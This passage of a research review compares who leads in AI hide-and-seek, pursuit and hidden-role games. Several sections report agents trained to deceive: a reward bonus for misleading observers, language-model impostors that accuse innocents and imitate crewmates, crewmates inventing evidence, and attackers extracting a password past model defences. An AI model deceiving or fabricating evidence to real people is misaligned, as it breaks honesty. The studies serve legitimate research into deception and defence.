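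Nolfi and Floreano also ran something close to the exploitability test that nobody has reported for OpenAI's agents. They stopped evolving the best predators and prey, then evolved new opponents against them from scratch. In the designs described so far, the new opponents always reached nearly perfect results, so even robots that could beat a wide range of opponents were highly exploitable.

The test turned out differently in another design, where both robots had a lamp and light sensors and could sense each other from a distance. Most prey now waited until the predator was about 10 centimetres away, then fled. In eight of ten attempts, the best new predators caught the prey less than 15 per cent of the time. New prey still learned to escape the best predators.

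The best predators that had evolved alongside these prey caught them at least 25 per cent of the time in nine of the ten original runs. The new predators failed because their first generations caught almost nothing, so evolution had no successes to build on. An exploitability test that starts from scratch can therefore miss a weakness that an existing opponent exploits.

### Both sides improve, but the prey gain

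A later experiment shows most clearly what happens when both sides improve. In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) evolved simulated robot predators and prey for 150,000 generations. The prey scored the fraction of the available time it lasted before the predator caught it, and the predator scored the rest, so a prey that lasted three quarters of the time scored 0.75 and its predator scored 0.25.

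The researchers used a training method designed to prevent cycling. Each side had 80 robots. For 100 generations at a time, ten of them evolved against ten varied opponents. The researchers then tested the evolved robots against all 80 opponents and kept the best overall. This removed changes that helped against the ten training opponents but hurt against the others. Machine-learning researchers similarly hold back some data to check that a model has learned more than its training examples.

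The final predators scored about 0.25 against the final prey, but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The final prey scored about 0.75 against the final predators and about 0.9 against predators from generation 10,000. Both sides had improved, but the prey had extended their lead, since their score against current opponents rose over the generations. Simione and Nolfi concluded that catching prey was harder than escaping under their conditions, although the prey never became impossible to catch.

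The predators also seem to have stopped improving earlier than the prey. Against the final prey, predators from generation 140,000 did significantly better than those from generation 30,000, but not significantly better than those from generation 40,000. Against the final predators, prey from generation 140,000 did significantly better than those from generation 70,000, but not significantly better than those from generation 80,000. With only five runs, these comparisons could easily have missed slow progress on either side.

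For comparison, the researchers ran a plain version in which every robot faced all 80 current opponents. After 150,000 generations, the robots did no better against ancient opponents than against recent ones, so competition alone had produced no measurable long-term progress, even with that many opponents. The robots' movements became more complex over the generations under the special method but not under the plain one.

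The 2025 comparison suggests that other methods also work. It tested four methods on predators and prey, each with a budget of 75 billion steps of play. Two drew opponents from a growing archive of earlier robots, a third pruned weak opponents from its archive, and the fourth was a newer version of Simione and Nolfi's method. All four led to global progress in the long term, though at very different rates, and the fourth did best.

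The 2025 study's results favour archives more than the 1998 results do, perhaps because its experiments were far longer. It also used a modern optimizer that keeps some momentum from earlier updates, which may help robots stay effective against older opponents.

### A hider that learns and a seeker that doesn't

In *Visual Hide and Seek*, Chen and colleagues programmed the seeker to move towards the hider if the hider was in view, and otherwise to go to the hider's last known position and then patrol a fixed series of points. The hider learned from first-person images, and lost if the seeker touched it within 1,000 steps. The seeker moved at 1.5 units per second, the standard hider at 2 and the slow hider at 1. Fast hiders could accelerate beyond 2.

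| Version | Games in which the hider escaped | Average survival (steps) | Average length of lost games (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard hider | 45% | 500 | 85 |
| Fast hider | 34% | 526 | 282 |
| Fast hider, rewarded for staying unseen | 33% | 406 | 114 |
| Standard hider, seeker searches at random | 23% | 277 | 65 |
| Standard hider, rewarded for staying unseen | 19% | 236 | 62 |
| Standard hider, random seeker and random maps | 18% | 291 | 140 |
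| Slow hider | 1% | 73 | 63 |

The last column can be calculated from the two before it if a game in which the hider escapes counts as 1,000 steps. It shows that most games were decided early. When the standard hider lost, it lasted only about 85 steps on average, compared with 41 for a hider that moved at random. The two players started each game facing each other, so the hider's first few moves probably mattered most, and a longer time limit might have made little difference.

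The seeker won most games in every version, but its lead depended heavily on speed. Halving the hider's speed cut its escape rate from 45 to 1 per cent. A faster hider survived slightly longer on average but escaped less often, in 34 per cent of games. With only about 100 test games per version, the difference between 45 and 34 per cent could be due to chance.

Making the seeker search at random roughly halved the hider's chance of escape. When the seeker followed a fixed patrol route, the hider could presumably learn where it would go next. The standard hider's 45 per cent escape rate may therefore reflect a weakness in the seeker's program as much as the hider's skill.

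A reward for staying unseen also made the standard hider much less likely to escape. A hider normally earned 0.001 points for each step it survived and lost 1 point when the seeker caught it. The extra reward added 0.001 points for each unseen step and subtracted 0.001 for each step in view, so the hider earned 0.002 points for surviving a step unseen but no immediate points for surviving one in view. The standard hider usually turned away from the seeker and ran while still in view. The extra reward made this method less attractive, which may explain why escapes fell even as the hider became much better at recognising when the seeker could see it.

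The slow hider tended to stay where an obstacle blocked the view between it and the seeker. The fast hider with the extra reward followed the seeker from behind, watching it while staying out of view. Many of the hiders' failures happened because their networks lacked memory and could not keep track of a seeker that had moved out of view.

The seeker never learned, so these results can't show whether either side would have kept its lead against an improving opponent. The same is true of Louette and colleagues' simulated drone pursuit, in which only the pursuer learned.

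### Hiding an object instead of oneself

In the game Cache, as in *AgentGarten*, the hider can do nothing once the search begins. However, Weihs and colleagues gave their hider an unusual advantage by letting it plan with an internal map, which it builds by exploring the home before it hides the object. For each of several possible hiding places, it simulates a seeker moving through the map to look for the object. The more steps the simulated seeker needs, the more likely the hider is to choose that place. It then goes there and picks an exact spot, such as inside a drawer or behind a television.

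People found most of the hider's objects, even though it hid them well. Their success rate was 13 percentage points lower in rooms where the hider had trained than in new ones. Knowing the rooms seems to have helped the hider, although the new rooms may also have been easier to search. The rules favour a patient seeker, because a hidden object cannot move when the seeker gets close.

### Strategies that a language model writes

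In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) had a language model write and rewrite the programs that play a pursuit game, which Rufus Isaacs had posed in 1951. A car chases a slower evader on an endless plane. The car can't turn sharply, but the evader can change direction at will. If the evader waits until the last moment to step sideways, it can end up inside the car's turning circle, and the car then has to drive away and come back.

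In each experiment, GPT-4o wrote 250 pursuer programs and 250 evader programs. After each match, it received the scores and the current programs and tried to write better ones. A match lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the evader's score was the number of steps it survived divided by 1,000. The researchers compared a simple method that kept only one program per side with methods that kept a varied collection. In a control, GPT-4o rewrote programs without seeing any scores.

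The best pursuers were complicated. Some searched through possible future moves at every step, and others ran a small evolutionary process to choose a direction. The best evaders used simple rules, such as predicting the pursuer's next position and moving away from it. Dharna and colleagues suggest that pursuers needed extensive search, while evaders only had to anticipate the pursuer's next move.

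The tournaments compared the methods for writing programs, not the two roles, so the evaders weren't necessarily winning. A complicated pursuer may well catch a simple evader most of the time. Differences between the methods' best programs could have been due to chance. The control also did well, especially at writing pursuers, probably because the model had already learned a lot about steering and pursuit from textbooks and public code.

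The same study included a contest in which attackers tried to make a language model reveal a password, and defenders tried to stop them without blocking harmless questions. Attackers got past six of seven existing defences. The researchers then had a model write new defences and tested them against 18 of the successful attackers. Within ten rounds of writing, none of the 18 could get the password.

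Dharna and colleagues conclude that defence seems easier than attack in this game. That resembles OpenAI's result, where hiders learned to counter ramps much faster than seekers had learned to use them. But each side was ahead when only it could improve, so testing whether the defenders' lead would last would require letting new attackers respond.

### What decided the lead

These contests use different measures of success, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but one can still sort them by who led and why.

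| Contest | Who led | Did the lead last? | What seems to have mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khepera robots, prey with short-range sensors | Advantage moved back and forth | No, strategies cycled | The prey noticed predators too late |
| Khepera robots, prey with cameras | Usually the prey | Both sides improved over 100 generations | Speed combined with good sensing |
| Simione and Nolfi's simulated robots | Prey, about 0.75 to 0.25 | Yes, and it grew | Catching was harder than escaping |
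| *Visual Hide and Seek* | Seeker in every version | Only the hider could learn | Relative speed and the opening moves |
| Cache, against people | Human seekers | The people did not train | The object could not move once hidden |

Speed had a large effect, but only when a player could sense enough to use it. The Khepera prey were always twice as fast as their predators, but they were generally ahead only when they had a camera and could see the predators coming. Better sensing also reduced the cycling, because a player could then use one flexible strategy instead of two that each had an obvious counter.

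How a contest is scored can change which side appears to be ahead. The standard hider in *Visual Hide and Seek* survived for half the available time on average, which makes it level with its seeker by Simione and Nolfi's measure, but it lost 55 per cent of its games. OpenAI's scoring penalises hiders less than either measure, since a spotted hider loses points only until it gets out of sight again.

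Terrain helped hiders in several of these games, but they could not change it. The robot prey could not build a barrier, so each escape gave them only a little time before the next attack. OpenAI's hiders could change the terrain and lock it in place during a head start, and a finished fort protected them for the rest of the game unless the seekers found a way in.

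## What happens when players hide an identity or a plan?

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, OpenAI's hiders win mostly by blocking the seekers' sight and access, so a seeker can know where they are and still lose. Seekers get no reward for working out that three hiders are behind a row of locked boxes. The agents also observe which team everyone is on, so no agent can hide its identity.

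One way to distinguish barricading from concealment is to ask how much the seekers would gain from learning the hiders' secret. Seekers outside a finished fort would gain little from learning who is inside. In a game where the hider picks one of several rooms, a seeker who knew the room would search it at once. The 2019 game involves some concealment, since a hider behind a wall is safer if the seeker doesn't know which wall, but its later stages mainly test building and breaking in.

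Concealment matters much more in hidden-role games such as Mafia and Werewolf. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) describes these as games where a team works towards a goal while adversaries hidden among its members try to sabotage it. The hidden players are usually few, but they know who is who. If the majority learned their identities, it could vote them out.

### One impostor and four crewmates

In *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022), five agents play on a simulated spaceship. Four are crewmates, who collect fuel cells from the corner rooms and deliver them to the centre, carrying at most two at a time. The fifth is an impostor, who tries to stop them with a short-range beam that freezes a crewmate for the rest of the game.

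Every 200 steps, or sooner if a crewmate sees the beam, the remaining players hold a vote that lasts 25 steps. They can't talk, but each sees how the others voted one step earlier and can change its own vote. A player with at least half of the final votes goes to jail. The crewmates win by delivering enough fuel or jailing the impostor, and the impostor wins when only one crewmate is still active.

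Both sides learned at the same time, with one agent always playing the impostor and four others always playing crewmates. Kopparapu and colleagues repeated the training ten times under the same rules, for a billion steps each time:

| Result that came to dominate | Training runs |
|---|---|
| Impostor wins by freezing crewmates | 5 |
| Crewmates win by voting | 3 |
| Crewmates win mainly by delivering fuel | 2 |

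Once one result dominated, the losing side won too rarely to learn a counter-strategy. The researchers call these results equilibria but note that they are not Nash equilibria, so the losing side may have had a better strategy that it never found. Someone who trained the agents only once could easily have concluded that the rules favour whichever side happened to win.

The crewmates also needed help to learn. The agents' critic received everyone's role and distance, and the agents had to practise predicting who the impostor was. Without these additions, the impostor came to dominate in all ten runs. When they were included, the crewmates' predictions improved early in the runs the crewmates went on to win. By the end, predictions were about equally good in all runs, presumably because impostors facing strong crewmates had improved too.

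Crewmates tended to work in pairs in the runs they won by delivering fuel, and partners often voted alike. Pairing is a good defence because when an impostor freezes one partner, the other is likely to see the impostor.

### A bonus for misleading others

Agents may not learn to deceive even when deception would be useful. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) tested this in a game called Rescue the General. Four blue soldiers know which direction a general is in and have to drag the general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier tries to find and shoot the general, and one green soldier gathers wood. Only the red soldier can see which team the others belong to.

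All three teams learned together. In four of the eight training runs, the red soldier also earned a bonus for actions that would mislead an observer about its team. The bonus comes from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief. If an observer sees a soldier take action a, its belief that the soldier is red should be multiplied by

ρ = π_red(a) / Σ P(z) π_z(a),

where P(z) is the observer's earlier belief that the soldier belongs to team z, and π_z(a) is how often soldiers of that team take the action in such a situation. The bonus is −log ρ.

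Suppose the observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the soldier is red. If red soldiers would take the action 60 per cent of the time and other soldiers 10 per cent, ρ is 3, so the observer's suspicion rises to 60 per cent and the red soldier loses reward. If red soldiers would take it 10 per cent of the time and others 35 per cent, ρ is 1/3, so suspicion falls to about 7 per cent and the red soldier gains reward.

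With the bonus, blue players assigned an average probability of 0.617 to each player's true team, compared with 0.707 without it. The margins of error are about 0.08 and 0.07, so there is only moderate evidence that the bonus made the red soldier harder to identify. Aitchison and colleagues calculate that a blue player who relied only on the size of each team would have averaged 0.659. Red soldiers without the bonus did not learn to deceive.

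The red soldier scored −10 for a rescue, +10 for a killing and +5 if time ran out. Its average score rose from −8.71 without the bonus to −7.21 with it. The paper gives no win rates, but these scores imply that blue rescued the general in 91 to 94 per cent of games without the bonus and 81 to 86 per cent with it. Better deception therefore helped the red soldier a little, but the soldier was alone against four and still lost most games.

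As in *Hidden Agenda*, one side in Aitchison and colleagues' game could become so dominant that learning stopped. They reduced this risk by removing a player from a randomly chosen team at the start of half the training games. They had also designed a voting system, but left it out because the agents never learned to use it effectively.

### Learning to accuse

Discussion gives the majority another way to share evidence and the hidden player another way to mislead. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to play a version of the video game Among Us. Four crewmates complete tasks in a grid of rooms while one impostor tries to kill them. Crewmates can't see what is happening while working on a task. When someone reports a body, each player speaks twice before a vote, and the player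 with the most votes is ejected. The crewmates win by finishing the tasks or ejecting the impostor.

A reward for winning tells a player very little about which of its sentences helped. Sarkar and colleagues therefore asked each living crewmate before and after every message whom it would vote for, and trained the crewmates to name the impostor. They also rewarded the speaker with

r = B_after − B_before,

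where B is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to the true impostor. If a message raises three crewmates' probabilities from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, the speaker earns 0.5. The impostor's reward for speaking has the opposite sign.

The researchers first trained only the crewmates, against a fixed impostor. These crewmates won about twice as often as crewmates trained only on the game's own rewards. The researchers then trained both sides in turn against earlier versions of each other, and the crewmates' win rate settled between 51 and 56 per cent in three separate runs. At each iteration, the researchers also trained a new impostor specifically to beat the current crewmates, as an approximate test of exploitability. After the first iteration, these impostors did not lower the crewmates' win rate by much.

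The impostors learned to accuse a crewmate in return and to imitate how crewmates talked. Crewmates who hadn't seen the murder sometimes believed the impostors. Crewmates also made up evidence when it helped persuade others to vote for the real impostor.

In early versions, the crewmates found a much easier method, which was to stay silent during the discussion and vote out whoever spoke, since only the impostor did. This won nearly every game but would have failed against an impostor who knew about the convention. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed, so that the others couldn't rely on everyone following the convention.

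### Larger language models, trained on one side or both

Several studies from 2026 use larger models, but many of them train against opponents that don't learn. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained every player on one team, rewarding them for identifying hidden roles and influencing votes. The team's win rate rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in six-player Werewolf, and from about 10 to 95 per cent with nine players.

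The hidden side can also gain when only it learns. In a shorter version of Werewolf, Zhang and colleagues trained a "minion", a player on the werewolf's team who knows who the werewolf is, to direct votes away from the werewolf. The team's win rate rose by between 4 and 48 percentage points, depending on the model. Neither experiment shows which side would lead if both kept learning.

Finding hidden players may be a more general skill than hiding from them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on three hidden-role games against a fixed opponent, Gemma-3-27B. They then tested it on six games, against both that opponent and one it had never met:

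| Qwen3-4B's task | Opponent | Wins before reinforcement learning | Wins after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the hidden players | Same as in training | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Find the hidden players | New | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Stay hidden | Same as in training | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Stay hidden | New | 37.5% | 37.5% |

As a finder, the model learned to share information, check claims against public evidence and vote with its teammates, which should help against almost any opponent. As a hider, it learned to accuse innocent players more often and to copy its opponents' phrasing, tactics that may have worked only against the opponent it trained against. The evidence for this difference between the roles is only suggestive, because it comes from one training run and one new opponent.

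The same study also tried self-play, in which one model learned to play both teams. This raised its win rate against Gemma from 57 to 69 per cent on the three training games, although it had not faced Gemma during training. But training collapsed after about 90 updates, when the model began generating text until it reached the length limit.

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, got further with self-play in Werewolf. One team always wins, however badly everyone plays, so poor moves by the winners can earn reward. The researchers used a second model to filter out low-quality messages and stopped training if it became unstable. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55 to 72 per cent. It is unclear from the paper whether the villagers in this comparison were trained too, so the result can't show that werewolves gain more when both sides improve.

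### Team sizes and voting rules

A simple calculation shows how much the rules matter. Suppose that each day the group votes out one player at random, and each night the hidden side removes one member of the majority. The hidden side wins once it is at least as large as the majority. With one impostor among five players and a vote on the first day, the majority wins with probability

1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 7/15,

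or 47 per cent. The first vote finds the impostor one time in five. If it fails, three players are left after the night, and the second vote succeeds one time in three. The same method gives results for other rules, and for a majority that is twice as likely as chance to vote out a hidden player:

| Players | Hidden players | What happens first | Majority wins, random votes | Majority wins, twice as accurate |
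|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | Vote | 47% | 80% |
| 5 | 1 | Night | 25% | 50% |
| 7 | 1 | Vote | 54% | 86% |
| 7 | 2 | Vote | 23% | 69% |

A majority that does twice as well as chance would be far ahead of its opponents under the first set of rules but only even with them under the second. Two extra crewmates help because the group can make one more mistaken vote without losing. Sarkar and colleagues likewise found that crewmates won much more often when there were more of them, and less often when they had more tasks to finish.

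The number of votes needed to remove a player also affects which side wins. If five players split their votes 2–1–1–1, the player with two votes is removed in the Among Us game but stays in *Hidden Agenda*, which requires half. Requiring fewer votes helps the majority if it is usually right but hurts it if it is easily misled. Kopparapu and colleagues could also shift the balance by changing how much fuel a crewmate can carry or how quickly the impostor can fire again. They chose settings that produced varied strategies, so the even split between their ten runs is partly a result of that choice.

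When the same model plays both sides, neither side has a stronger model, but the model may still play one role better than the other. *SocialGym* (2026) reports such matches for ten models. In Chameleon, where one player must blend in without knowing the secret word, the hidden side won at least 90 per cent of games with every model. In Undercover, where the hidden players have a slightly different word from everyone else, the hidden side won between 0 and 67 per cent of games, depending on the model.

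Even the Chameleon result may partly reflect a weakness the players share. In tests by He and colleagues, untrained Qwen3-4B gave away the secret word in 90 per cent of its clues, which makes it easy for the chameleon to hide. Win rates also depend on the opponent. Playing as the werewolves, GPT-5-mini won 89 per cent of games against other models but only 37 per cent against itself.

In Avalon, another hidden-role game, the "evil" players know one another and the "good" players have to work out who they are. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) describes the game as structurally harder for the good side. Against GPT-5.4, the agent in that study won 27 per cent of its games as good and 64 per cent as evil. This gap fits the description, but the agent might also have been better at playing evil roles.

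### Making a hider reveal its route

In all these games, hidden players have to act to win, and their actions can give them away. The finders can wait for such evidence or try to provoke it, as a robot seeker does in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*. The robot knows the hider's possible routes, but not which one the hider has chosen.

The seeker starts by treating all routes as equally likely. When it sees the hider make a move a, it updates its belief b in each route g with Bayes' rule:

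new b(g) = π_g(a) b(g) / Σ π_h(a) b(h),

where π_g(a) is the probability of that move on route g, and the sum runs over all routes h. Suppose there are four routes. In a corridor where every route continues to the right, seeing the hider go right leaves each belief at 25 per cent. At a junction where each route goes a different way, a single move can identify the route.

The researchers call such places critical decision points. To find them, the seeker goes through the map in advance and adds up how much the routes disagree about the next move at each position:

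M(s) = Σ D(π_g, π_h), over all pairs of routes g and h,

where D measures the difference between two sets of move probabilities. Positions with a high M are the most informative places to observe the hider.

The seeker plans five steps ahead, trying to get closer to the hider and drive it towards a decision point. It first shows itself to the hider, which makes the hider evade it. Once the hider is near a decision point, the seeker moves out of its view. The hider then continues along its route, and the seeker can see which way it turns and go to intercept it.

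In a real room, a seeker using the new method caught the hider in 27 steps on average. This was 59 per cent fewer than the 66 steps needed by a seeker that explored at random, and 47 per cent fewer than the 51 needed by one that just moved closer whenever it saw the hider. The new method was also faster on average in all four simulated environments. In the simulations, the seeker that just moved closer often stayed in view, so the hider kept dodging instead of revealing its intended destination.

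These experiments show that a seeker can gain from provoking a hider whose possible plans it knows. They don't show how people would respond, because the hider was simulated or driven by one of the researchers along a set route. The hider never changed its plan during a game or learned from being caught. A hider that understood the method could take a misleading turn at a junction while the seeker was watching, or choose a route that shares its early turns with many others.
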